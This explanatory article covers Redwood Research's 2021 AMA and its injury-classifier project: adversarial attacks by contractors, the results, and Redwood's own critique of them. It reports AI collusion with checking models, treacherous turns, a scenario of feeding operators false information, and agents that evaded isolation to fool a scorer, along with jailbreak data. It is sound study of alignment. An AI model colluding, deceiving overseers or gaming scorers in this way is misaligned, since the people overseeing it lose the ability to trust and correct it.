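# Buck Shlegeris's 2021 AMA on Redwood Research and applied alignment research

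## The October 2021 AMA and Redwood Research at the time

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. It began its first project in August 2021. In October 2021 its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, opened a public question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021) is an early record of what Redwood meant to do and why its staff thought the work would help.

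In an AMA ("ask me anything"), the host writes an opening post, readers ask questions in separate comments, and the host spends a day or so replying. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also sat on Redwood's board, ran his own *AMA* the same way that spring.

Shlegeris posted the invitation early on Tuesday 5 October and promised answers mostly on Wednesday and Thursday. Staff replied from the afternoon of 6 October until shortly before midnight on 8 October (UTC). Readers asked twenty questions, of which Shlegeris answered seventeen and one went unanswered. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, answered one about what it would take for the field to employ a thousand researchers and engineers, and Bill Zito, the chief operating officer, answered one about Redwood's legal form. Thomas also posted a near-identical invitation on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI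 risk, and on its sister site for specialists, the Alignment Forum.

The thread mostly records Shlegeris's own thinking, even where he writes "we". Two weeks earlier, in *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) called his list of lessons "very Buck-centric" and warned that his coworkers probably disagreed with parts of it. They may also have disagreed with some of his AMA answers.

### Redwood in the autumn of 2021

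In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a 2025 conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled that Redwood began when he and several others dropped a different project in mid-2021 to do empirical alignment research. Greenblatt joined later, around December 2021. Redwood was still new to most readers when the AMA opened. The *October 2021 Newsletter* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group where Shlegeris had worked, introduced it as a new organisation that had just launched its website.

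Redwood had a staff of ten, according to the opening post. Thomas, Shlegeris and Zito ran the organization. Zito also worked as a software engineer, and Shlegeris listed himself and Thomas in his project description as part of a full-time technical team of six.

The board had three members: Thomas (Redwood's chief executive), Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano had left OpenAI earlier in 2021, largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions, as he explained in his own AMA. He now ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, and had suggested a project similar to the one Redwood was pursuing. Karnofsky was a head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became Redwood's largest known backer. According to the EA Forum's topic page on Redwood, Open Philanthropy had given it more than $9.4 million by July 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing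 Fund, another grant-maker interested in long-run risks, had given it nearly $1.3 million. The board was therefore well informed about Redwood's work but not very independent of it.

One reader asked whether investors might someday profit from Redwood. Zito replied that Redwood was a nonprofit with no plans to make profits, and he thought it less likely than OpenAI to end up with a for-profit arm. He could imagine it earning revenue, for instance by consulting for AI companies on aligning their models.

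The field around Redwood was small enough that a ten-person nonprofit could reasonably hope to matter. Shlegeris remembered MIRI, which had more or less given up on its main technical programme, and scattered academics and graduate students. Most of the students' supervisors did not share their worry about AI takeover. The AI company Anthropic had only recently started and was competing with Redwood for recruits.

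### The ideas the answers take for granted

The people asking questions knew the vocabulary, and the answers rarely stop to explain it.

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers want. This is difficult partly because engineers train modern systems rather than writing their goals in line by line. They show a neural network many examples, score its outputs, and let an automatic procedure adjust the network until the scores improve. A network that scores well in training may still behave badly in a situation the training never covered, or may have learned something slightly different from what its makers wanted. People can often see and correct bad outputs from today's systems, but they can't do this reliably when the work is too difficult for them to judge. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that current techniques depend on human supervision, and that humans will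 not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) Progress on present models therefore does not settle the matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a much later piece, an Anthropic researcher judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but still considers the overall problem hard and unsolved.

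Redwood described itself as longtermist, meaning that it gave great weight to how the long-run future goes, and this was why it cared about the superhuman case. Its staff were worried about existential risk (x-risk), which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

"Prosaic alignment" is work on aligning advanced AI that assumes people will build it with roughly today's machine-learning methods. MIRI had pursued the older alternative, which was to understand the mathematics of rational agents first. The prosaic approach lets researchers run experiments now on systems that resemble the ones they worry about, but its weakness is that the resemblance may fail. Conjecture, another alignment lab with a prosaic focus like Redwood's, thought this weakness was less serious than it looks, because hands-on experience of building alignment methods could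 be useful even if AGI turned out to have an architecture unlike modern neural networks.

The thread took its title from the split between theoretical and applied alignment research. A theorist proposes a way of training or checking a powerful system and looks for reasons why it would fail, often without touching a real model. An applied researcher takes such an idea and finds out how to make it work. Shlegeris gave amplification and transparency as examples of ideas that need this applied work. In amplification, people work with AI assistants to answer questions they couldn't answer alone, and the answers are then used to train a stronger system. Transparency means tools for seeing what happens inside a network. Both are easy to describe but hard to carry out. A theorist can assume a supply of sound human judgements, whereas an applied team has to recruit the judges, write their instructions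 and catch their mistakes. Shlegeris uses the term "theory-practice gap" for the difference between what a scheme could achieve in principle and what people can make it do.

The last idea is adversarial training, the central method of Redwood's first project, which was to build a classifier that stops a story-writing model from describing injuries. In adversarial training, people search for inputs on which a model fails and train it on those, rather than only on examples they have already collected. Shlegeris's project description gives an example in which the prompt is "I aimed my gun at the man and pulled the trigger" and the continuation is "It had the effect that you'd expect." Any reader can tell that the man has been shot, but the continuation doesn't mention a wound, and the classifier passed it as safe. Such a passage is called an adversarial example. The team can label it correctly,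 add it and others like it to the training data, retrain the classifier, and then search for more failures.

MIRI's newsletter, which also pointed readers to the AMA, carried a comment on Redwood's project from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's senior researcher and usually a severe critic of alignment proposals. He expected the basic project to succeed, but wondered whether people would always find new ways to fool the classifier after it had learned from the first batch of tricks, and how many harmless continuations it would have to reject to catch all the violent ones. He added, as praise, that he could not tell from the description what Redwood would find.

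### The opening statement

The AMA's first post contains a short, edited excerpt from a longer document on Redwood's setup and plans. Most of the excerpt is about how to choose what to work on.

Redwood's stated goal was to grow into a lab that does a lot of alignment work that its staff considered especially valuable and that "wouldn't have happened elsewhere". Under the second condition, a useful result counts for little if an AI company would have produced it a few months later anyway. When a reader asked for an example of the stranger, more theory-driven projects mentioned in the longer document, Shlegeris named imitative generalization. In this proposed training scheme, humans judge hypotheses written in a form they can read, and an AI then uses the approved ones on questions that people cannot check directly. He guessed that it might be quite hard to get industry labs to put in the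 effort to make this work. If Redwood did it first, the labs could perhaps adopt the result.

In the statement, Redwood also commits to thinking about its research "from an explicit perspective of wanting to align superhuman systems". In practice this meant asking how fundamentally limited a family of techniques is, and whether it would be a useful tool for aligning highly capable systems or "a dead end". A reader quoted this passage to Shlegeris and asked how the injury work might generalise. He answered that he did not expect anyone to be able to apply the process itself to the problems Redwood cared about. He still thought it a useful step, because researchers would find more advanced methods easier to study once they understood the simple one well. On this reading, a technique with known limits could pass the test if it led to useful further work. That is sensible, but it makes the test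 easier to pass, since almost any competent piece of work does so, and the result then depends on the researcher's judgement about which next steps are real.

Although Redwood was focused on superintelligence, Shlegeris expected it to be quite interested in fixing the faults of existing models, because he thought it healthy for researchers to grapple with concrete problems. But he added that the staff would want to think carefully about which problems to work on and which techniques they hoped to improve by solving them. This caution follows from the rest of the plan. Companies have commercial reasons to fix many of the faults in their products, and some faults may disappear as models improve, so fixing one is worth a small nonprofit's time mainly when researchers learn something from it about a method that later systems will need. Redwood's work on violence in stories was an example. Redwood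 had no particular interest in cleaning up fan fiction, and Yudkowsky remarked that a classifier for scenes in which a character speaks aloud would have posed basically the same problem.

### Reading the thread as evidence

The AMA consists of quick answers to questions from the public. On the evening of 7 October, Shlegeris posted four substantial replies in 27 minutes, on subjects ranging from the relevance of the injury project to the state of alignment research in ten years. Some readers asked him to imagine failures, such as Redwood having wasted hundreds of researcher-years by 2027, or the big labs having ignored its excellent tools by 2035. Others asked about hiring or academia. One reader asked how anybody could be sure that staff, and not a text model, had written the answers. Shlegeris replied with a suggestion written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, about a year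 before ChatGPT was released.

Shlegeris and Thomas hedged heavily, and the hedging seems sincere. When asked how much extra alignment research would change the odds of catastrophe, Shlegeris offered three percentages and said that he had "just made these second two numbers up right now". He wrote that he had no good answer about the role of governance compared with other kinds of coordination. Thomas introduced his forecast of the field's future with the words "To wildly speculate". It would be a mistake to hold either man to such figures as if they came from a model. Their arguments are a better guide to what Redwood believed, especially those that also appear in the more careful posts the thread links to.

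The thread was also a recruiting notice. The opening post advertised jobs in research, engineering and office operations, and the readers were friendly. Years later, discussing how Redwood had presented its first paper, Shlegeris said that the organization had felt a lot of pressure in this period to "project strength and project competence", partly because it was competing with Anthropic for hires, and that he regretted it. The AMA shows less of this habit than his remark might suggest. For example, he told potential applicants that Redwood might succeed at its projects and then find that they were useless, which felt like a big risk to him.

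Some questions went unanswered, including a follow-up about how the training materials for newcomers had improved. The more serious gap is the twentieth question, in which a reader asked Shlegeris how likely it was that standard machine-learning research would solve Redwood's problems anyway in the pursuit of better performance, and whether that worry affected the choice of projects. This question bears directly on the condition that the work would not have happened elsewhere. The lack of a reply is probably not significant, since the question arrived 44 minutes after the last staff answer.

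In one reply, he predicted that people with practical needs would do most of the future work on training language models from human feedback, because companies would want to draw out what their models know. In another, he said that the importance of research motivated by existential risk depended mainly on whether most of the alignment problem appears in a smaller form in systems short of AGI. If it does, he thought, people who never think about existential risk will do much more of the necessary work. He did not say whether the injury classifier was work that such people would do.

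## The injury classifier: design, rationale and results

Redwood's injury classifier was one half of a system for continuing stories. A generator wrote the next sentence of a piece of fan fiction, and the classifier estimated the chance that a human reader would say the sentence described someone getting hurt. If the estimate exceeded a fixed threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another until one passed, a method called rejection sampling.

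Redwood made the generator by training GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, on stories from FanFiction.net. It used only the first files in alphabetical order, which were mostly about the teenage spy Alex Rider. According to *Redwood Research's current project*, the model supplied "Alex" about 70% of the time when a story's narrator had to give his name.

The classifier learned from human labels, so Redwood had to define injury. The appendices to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the project's paper, give the definition. A continuation counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so labellers had to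 ask about borderline cases such as vampires and the Terminator.

A filter that rejects everything never lets an injury through, so Redwood also needed a test of quality. People compared a filtered and an unfiltered continuation of the same prompt, and Redwood wanted them to prefer the filtered one about half the time. Shlegeris saw early on that this test could be too easy. Fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so on random prompts the test mostly checks whether the filter leaves peaceful scenes alone. Violent prompts are a harder test. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog article about the project, shows a batch of continuations for a scene with a nuclear bomb, in which only the opening of an author's note passed.

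As a second step, Redwood planned to train a single generator that avoided injuries without a filter, using the classifier's score as the reward. This would have removed the need for repeated sampling, and the team could have checked the new generator with the classifier, which would take less effort than using people. Redwood started on this and then dropped it. The staff reasoned that the step would mainly save computing time, and that they could save it more easily by training the generator with ordinary methods until it was right 99.9% of the time and building the classifier into the same network. They later said that they no longer completely stood by this reasoning.

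### The case for the project

Shlegeris saw the injury classifier as analogous to a safeguard for a future system that must never do some particular thing, such as deceive its creators. The system's makers would have a slow but trustworthy way of checking whether an output does it, which might be a person looking closely or people working with AI assistants. Because this check would be too slow to run on every output, they would need a fast classifier that imitates it and errs on the side of caution. The classifier could reject many harmless outputs but must never pass a dangerous one. In Redwood's version, injury stood in for the forbidden behaviour and the human labeller for the slow check.

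In the AMA, Shlegeris distinguished two claims: that this problem resembles part of the superintelligence problem, and that getting better at solving it would help. The second needed more defence because he did not expect the process itself to carry over. One reason he gave for it was that researchers need a baseline. Machine-learning papers often report that a new technique beats an old one when the old one would have done as well if applied carefully, and the researchers have little incentive to do that. Anyone who later proposed something more elaborate than plain adversarial training would need to know how well plain adversarial training could work.

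He also expected the simple and advanced methods to share many practical problems. In some proposals, the people searching for failures have powerful machine-learning tools to help them. Shlegeris saw a continuum between that and hiring people to trick a classifier by hand, so details settled now would not need settling again. He took as his example *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, an earlier project led by Christiano, which trained a model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. It sorted out basic questions about training from human judgements, though nobody thought it solved alignment. That project dealt with average quality, and Redwood wanted to do the same for worst-case behaviour, where a single failure matters.

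The argument assumes that AI systems will not collude, and Shlegeris said in reply to another reader's question that the research is most useful if this holds. If a model helping to check another cooperates with it to hide bad behaviour, the check may find nothing. He thought collusion quite plausible, especially if a company could afford to train its most advanced system from scratch only a few times, so that the checking models were closely related to the model under test.

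Christiano made his own case for the project in a separate post, warning that he might be biased. He worried that people would fail to recognise bad behaviour when they saw it, and that a model would behave well in training and then turn on them once it had the chance. He spent most of his time on the first problem. For the second, one of the main concrete remedies he knew of was to test the model in huge numbers of simulated situations that seemed to offer such a chance. He wanted AI companies to have large departments doing this by the time their models became dangerous, staffed by people with years of practice, and he saw Redwood's daily work as an early form of it. The task was also suitably easy, since a model should be able to detect that someone has been stabbed without learning much new about the world, yet ordinary training still leaves rare failures.

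Christiano conceded a deep difference between Redwood's classifier and the model he feared. The classifier makes "honest mistakes" when it passes an injury, for example because it has lost track of a pronoun, while the feared model would be biding its time and so would have a reason to distinguish tests from real opportunities. He thought this made the project perhaps half as useful, rather than a hundred times less useful. That was a guess, but the difference turned out to matter a good deal.

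### What the 2022 paper found

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported on only the first step in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with three sentences of story and one continuation, and then attacked it in three rounds.

In the manual round, contractors wrote stories on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if it scored below 5% and they believed someone in it got hurt. This produced 1,492 training snippets. In the second round, the team had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful attacks and kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, which added 12,514 snippets. In the last round, contractors edited injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. This added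 4,904 snippets. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data so far, removing enough ordinary snippets to keep the total at 166,210, so that any difference would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. The model tended to find harmless passages that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output lacked variety, so the project kept using people to write them.

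For the final tests, Ziegler and colleagues set the thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so a continuation passed only if the classifier put the chance of injury below about 0.2%. Readers still preferred the filtered text in 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons with unfiltered text, so the filter had little effect on their preferences. The team then ran all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious.

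| Classifier | Injurious snippets missed (of 2,447) | Harmless snippets rejected | Estimated failures per 100,000 accepted continuations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

On ordinary stories, the baseline classifier, which had seen no adversarial examples, did about as well as the others. The low threshold accounted for this performance, and training on three rounds of attacks added no improvement that the test could detect. The low threshold was practical because the system could discard a quarter of harmless continuations and draw new ones. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that this might not hold for other kinds of writing.

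Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a new adversarial example against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes respectively. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier versions. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses predated adversarial training.

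The successful attacks on the final classifier also seemed milder than those on the baseline. The worst of ten attacks on the baseline involved a character who had lost his only hand. The worst of ten on the final classifier implied, through a scene in the afterlife, that somebody's father had died. This evidence is thin because one researcher rated only ten snippets per classifier. The adversarial snippets were also harder to judge, with two labellers disagreeing on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

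### How many nines

Shlegeris had described the goal as some number of "nines" of reliability, where 99.99% is four nines. He was unsure how many to aim for, but suggested enough that Redwood would have to do something new to reach them. Christiano wanted as many as possible and told readers to think of 10 to 30.

The final classifier rejected 24.5% of the 97,586 harmless test snippets and accepted about 73,700. It also accepted two injurious snippets, a rate of roughly 2.7 per 100,000 accepted. This rate is slightly off as an estimate for the working system, which keeps sampling until a continuation passes. In that system, a prompt whose continuations mostly fail still yields an accepted continuation, but such prompts are scarce among the accepted test snippets. The appendices to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* correct for this by generating 100 more continuations per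 prompt, measuring the share *p* that the classifier accepts, and weighting the prompt by 1/*p*. The corrected rate is 2.2 per 100,000. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval in the table, because a few missed snippets with large weights could raise the rate substantially.

Either figure puts the filtered text at between four and five nines, while unfiltered text has an injury rate of 2.4%. But Christiano was talking about the false negative rate, the share of injurious continuations that get through, and two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, or three nines.

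Nobody could have confirmed ten nines of reliability by sampling. If a classifier fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent samples is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*r* samples with no failures. For a rate of one in 10¹⁰, this means 3 × 10¹⁰ labelled samples. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 snippets at about $10,000, so labelling for the test would cost around $10 billion, excluding the cost of finding enough injurious passages.

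This is why the team also measured how long people took to break the classifier. The 26 minutes they took is not very long. Attack time gives some evidence about failures too rare to sample, but only about those that a particular group of attackers can find.

### Redwood's second look

In its upbeat first public summary of the results, Redwood noted that finding a failure by random sampling would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Readers objected that this was the wrong comparison, because a contractor without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When Redwood compared contractors with and without the tool, it found that the tool made them somewhat less than twice as fast. Another reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and asked whether merely doubling the attack time meant that the project had worked.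 A member of the team replied that he had also hoped for more.

In September 2022 Redwood published a franker assessment. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation, and had fallen "well short of that target". Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, a colleague used the rewriting tool to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, placed between a tender conversation and nonsense about patrol vehicles. This took about 40 minutes, and the classifier scored the chance of injury at 0.10%, below the threshold. Redwood said the tone of its first summary had been too positive, expressed regret for the misleading impression, and added a notice to the original post.

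It offered three explanations. The first was that the training examples were mostly borderline. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to write about an injury that barely counted. One typical example only hinted that someone's throat had been slit the day before. There was little reason to expect training on such examples to improve the classifier on explicit injuries like exploding eyes.

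Redwood had also retrained the model too rarely, only once while contractors were using the final tool, so the contractors could repeat tricks that had already worked. The staff suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning the style of these attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. They thought many small rounds of retraining would have stopped the old tricks from working and forced the contractors to look for new ones. A follow-up check also cast doubt on the gain. With the threshold set at an ordinary 50%, the final classifier still passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, although people had labelled most such attacks injurious. The model was probably too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written examples.

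The third explanation was that the task let a classifier fail simply because it did not understand the story. Using a larger model would fix many such failures but teach people little about alignment. The catastrophes Redwood feared, such as a system hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false information, take skill. A system capable of causing them should find it easy to avoid doing so if its training gives it the right incentives. Redwood now thought it should have counted only vividly described injuries and made a retrained generator the end product, so that only a model that knew how to describe an injury could fail. This would have meant returning to the project's second step, which Redwood had dropped.

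This was partly foreseeable. Christiano had distinguished mistakes from treachery, and in September 2021 Shlegeris tried to account for the distinction by not counting the classifier's failures when the generator also failed to understand that someone was hurt. He admitted that he did not know how to define this exemption precisely. The published tests did not use it and counted any injury that human labellers recognised.

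Redwood concluded only that robustness on a hard task is difficult to achieve for a team that makes a lot of mistakes. Its own choices could explain the weak results, so it did not take them as proof that adversarial training fails. For its next experiments, it chose simple tasks that a computer can check automatically. One of these, mentioned in Astral Codex Ten, was deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced.

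### Similar work elsewhere

One critic on the EA Forum pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had collected adversarial examples for text models before Redwood did, and asked whether their work was also exciting alignment research if Redwood's was. Ziegler and colleagues compare their approach to an earlier project in which people tried to break a detector of offensive speech and the researchers trained it on the successful attacks. A defender of Redwood's project replied that it had different goals and didn't duplicate the other research, but agreed that the other research was about as helpful for alignment. The critic accepted that Redwood had started with an easier task, gained an extra nine of reliability from it, and pursued the problem more thoroughly.

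The critic also wanted evidence that such work improves safety more than it improves AI in general. The defender thought that nobody had good evidence of this kind for any line of research, and argued from common sense that people get better at finding a model's failures by practising. That is a fair argument for someone doing the work, but a weaker one for giving it to a nonprofit that meant to do what others would not. The project remains distinctive mostly for its extreme reliability target, which it missed.

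### Output classifiers in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now use classifiers to guard their products, and human attackers do much of the testing. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on synthetic text generated from written rules, and uses them to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours, attackers found no single method that drew detailed answers from it to every test question. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months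 apart, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. False positives do more harm in a product than they did in Redwood's experiment, because a customer whose request is blocked cannot draw another sample. Anthropic accepted many of them when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by August it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, and it warns in its *System Card* (2026) that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests.

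## How applied research was meant to reduce catastrophic risk

Redwood did not intend to build advanced AI itself, so its research could reduce catastrophic risk only if the companies building such systems used the results. Several readers of the AMA asked Shlegeris how that would happen. In his answers, and in an essay from the previous month, he described a process in which theorists propose alignment schemes, applied researchers get them working, and companies adopt them because doing so has become fairly easy.

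### The theory-practice gap

In *The theory-practice gap* (2021), Shlegeris compared the capability of AI systems with that of the "unaligned benchmark", the system a company would get by training purely for general capability. The company would not know how this system thinks and could direct it toward some goals but not others. An aligned system has to be nearly as capable, or companies will be tempted to build the unaligned one.

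Shlegeris divided the capability of an aligned system into two parts. The first is what people can achieve with AI assistants under a scheme such as amplification. He expected this to fall short of the benchmark, because a system restricted to reasoning that people can follow cannot use concepts that people grasp slowly or not at all. The second is what he called "empirical generalization". A network trained to behave well on questions people can check might also behave well on questions they can't. This isn't guaranteed, but he saw one strong argument for it, which is that AGI may think in fairly human concepts if it grows out of language models trained on human writing. Many people disagreed with him about that.

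In symbols that Shlegeris did not use, let *U* be the capability of the unaligned benchmark, *H* the capability that people with AI assistants can reach, and *G* the extra capability that generalization provides. Even in theory, the aligned system falls short of the benchmark by *U* − (*H* + *G*). Practical problems reduce its capability by a further amount *T*, the theory-practice gap, so the best aligned system anyone can build in practice has a capability of *H* + *G* − *T*.

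Shlegeris included different kinds of problems in *T*. Human feedback is a nuisance to collect and needs quality control. A scheme may not fit the way engineers end up building powerful AI. For instance, if the only workable method were to simulate the evolution of competing creatures, there might be no way to supply the trustworthy reward signal that amplification needs. And some questions may be too hard to compute, such as whether any input makes a model do the wrong thing. Some readers objected that the last two problems sound like limits of the theory. Shlegeris had grouped them with the practical problems to argue that existing schemes did not look good enough even if all of these problems went away.

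The value of narrowing *T* depends on the other quantities. Researchers who expect good generalization see *T* as almost the whole problem. The stereotypical MIRI employee, as Shlegeris described him, thinks *H* and *G* are both small, so that even closing the gap completely would leave a system that was neither very powerful nor very aligned. Shlegeris's own view was between these two, and he was nervous. He gave about a 30% chance that, before AGI, someone would find a scheme that clearly solved most of the problems with the current ones. In the AMA he said he would be fairly surprised if anyone could find techniques he was confident in without more theoretical progress, and Redwood planned to get that theory from collaborators elsewhere.

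One reader asked which theory-practice gap Redwood was trying to reduce. Shlegeris named the family of schemes that use adversarial training to improve a model's worst-case behaviour. The injury classifier used the simplest of these, in which people come up with the adversarial examples.

### Pressure and inconvenience

Another reader asked him to imagine that by 2035 Redwood had built tools that made the best models far safer with almost no loss in performance, but that too few of the richest labs had used them. Shlegeris explained this failure with a simple model in which a lab builds aligned AI if the pressure on it to use sufficiently reliable alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them.

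The pressure can come from a lab's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. Shlegeris noted that all five already play a part when companies spend money on animal welfare, environmental costs or diversity.

An alignment technique can be quite inconvenient to use even if it is competitive, meaning that the aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and costs no more to train. It may need different algorithms or software, or a more complicated process. It may need a capable, independent red team to look for failures in the system, and managers who take the team's concerns seriously. It may also need work that the company building the system is bad at. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with human labellers and so underuse methods that involve them. He expected the leading companies to be good at machine-learning research, running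 enormous computer systems, raising money and selling products, but he thought alignment might require quite different abilities.

In Shlegeris's deliberately silly example, building an aligned AGI requires writing the training code in Haskell, a language much less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning is not fundamentally harder in Haskell, so the finished system need not be any worse. But the existing libraries are all in Python, so a company would have to do a lot of tedious rewriting before it could train anything. Under moderate pressure, it would probably not bother. If an outside group had already rewritten the libraries, trained a small model with them and found the bugs, the same pressure might be enough to make the company switch.

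Redwood hoped to be an outside group that tried techniques out in miniature, so that companies could feel confident that somebody had dealt with the practical problems and could get help from people who had done it before. Shlegeris said in the AMA that the work was aimed at labs that were "already fairly motivated" to use such techniques. He had no plans to increase the pressure on less motivated labs. He did not want to promote techniques heavily in the press, although he thought prominent publications were probably useful, and he said he wouldn't be shocked if Redwood eventually began urging companies to do more.

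On this model, a good technique can go unused for three reasons. First, the company may not care. Shlegeris would have found this rather surprising, because he thought people could persuade basically all existing labs to do fairly easy things, especially if the effective altruism movement spent a substantial part of its resources on a few decisions. Second, the company may care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient. He thought much of the point of applied research was to make this less likely. Third, the technique may not be competitive, and then even heavy pressure might fail unless it was enough to make the whole world accept a worse system.

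The model shows why a small technical group might matter without having any power over the companies. But pressure and inconvenience are probably less separate than they are in the model. Regulators and employees can hardly demand a technique that nobody has shown to work, so a convincing demonstration may increase the pressure as well as reduce the inconvenience. The model also describes one lab at a time, while the danger depends on all the labs that can build a dangerous system.

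### Yearly rehearsals

Shlegeris thought alignment could be solved to varying degrees, and that a solution was more complete if companies could use it conveniently. He asked readers to suppose that theorists announced next week that the solution was a combination of amplification, imitative generalization and "this new crazy thing we just invented". In that case, he thought, applied researchers should try it on the most capable models available, fix the problems they found, and repeat this every year. Whichever company eventually built AGI could hire these researchers, who would by then be experts. He compared the exercise to a fire drill and called it an "anytime alignment plan", a phrase he had picked up from someone else.

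The repetition matters because the models keep changing. A procedure that worked on last year's system may need new tools or different labeller instructions for this year's, and a team that practises annually finds this out before the stakes are high. But a rehearsal can't show that the method will work on a system much more capable than any it has been tried on, which was the case Redwood cared about most.

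This reasoning also explains his interest in imitative generalization, the scheme built on human-readable hypotheses, which he thought companies might be reluctant to develop. He was "particularly excited" about projects that took a theorist's specific proposal and dealt with its practical difficulties. A nonprofit is also likely to fail at a scheme that takes so much work. When a reader asked how Redwood might have wasted its time by 2027, Shlegeris suggested it might have tried to implement imitative generalization and found it too hard. He wasn't sure whether to count that as a failure, since other researchers can learn from a negative result.

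### The assumption that AI systems do not collude

Redwood hoped to prepare the way for techniques that use AI systems to help find other systems' failures. Shlegeris said these techniques seemed most likely to work if people could build competitive systems that do well on average on their training data. His main doubt about this assumption was that a model might collude with the models checking it.

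The obvious precaution is to train the checking model separately, from scratch, but this may cost too much. If a rival can build a powerful unaligned system with one full training run, a company that needs several is no longer competitive. Shlegeris thought collusion quite plausible even between separately trained systems. The company might have to let them communicate to keep up with its rivals. They might also cooperate without communicating, each working out what the other would do and acting accordingly, which philosophers call acausal trade. Some people believed the techniques might work even if no one could be confident that the models wouldn't collude. Shlegeris had no strong opinion on this.

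*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had discovered a way to communicate, and that many of them worked together on ways to fool an automated scorer.

### The size of the risk

Shlegeris guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century was about 25%. He imagined it falling to 15% if the world produced twice as much alignment research motivated by existential risk, adjusted for quality, and rising to 35% if it produced half as much. He had no explicit model, and he would not have been surprised if two hours of thought had noticeably changed the 15% and 35% figures. He concluded from these numbers only that this research is really important.

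These numbers can hold only for modest changes in the amount of research. If each doubling of research lowers the risk by ten percentage points, the risk in per cent is 25 − 10 log₂ *x*, where *x* is the amount of research relative to the 2021 expectation. The risk would reach zero when *x* is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, and Shlegeris gave no sign of believing that six times as much research would make AI perfectly safe.

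He separately estimated that "maybe 30%" of the risk from AI accidents comes from situations in which researchers have more or less solved alignment in time but the relevant labs don't use the solutions. This figure is unrelated to his 30% chance that theorists would find a good scheme. Accidents here exclude deliberate misuse, which he considered serious but did not quantify. If the whole 25% were accident risk, unused solutions would account for 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 percentage points, and any allowance for misuse would lower that figure. Making techniques more convenient could remove only part of this risk, since some companies might not care and some techniques might not be competitive. So on his numbers, most of the danger came from other sources, largely from not having a solution at all. Applied research could help with that too, by showing which proposals fail in practice.

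Shlegeris also thought the risk was lower in worlds where medium-sized alignment failures give people a warning. He was unsure whether research would matter less there, because frightened people would still need methods that keep working as AI improves, and he did not think concern would reliably lead people to solve the problem.

In the 2025 podcast, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, in which he included human power grabs, at about 50%. He and Shlegeris were estimating slightly different things, so Greenblatt's higher figures don't show that Redwood had become that much more pessimistic.

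### Pressure on the companies in 2025 and 2026

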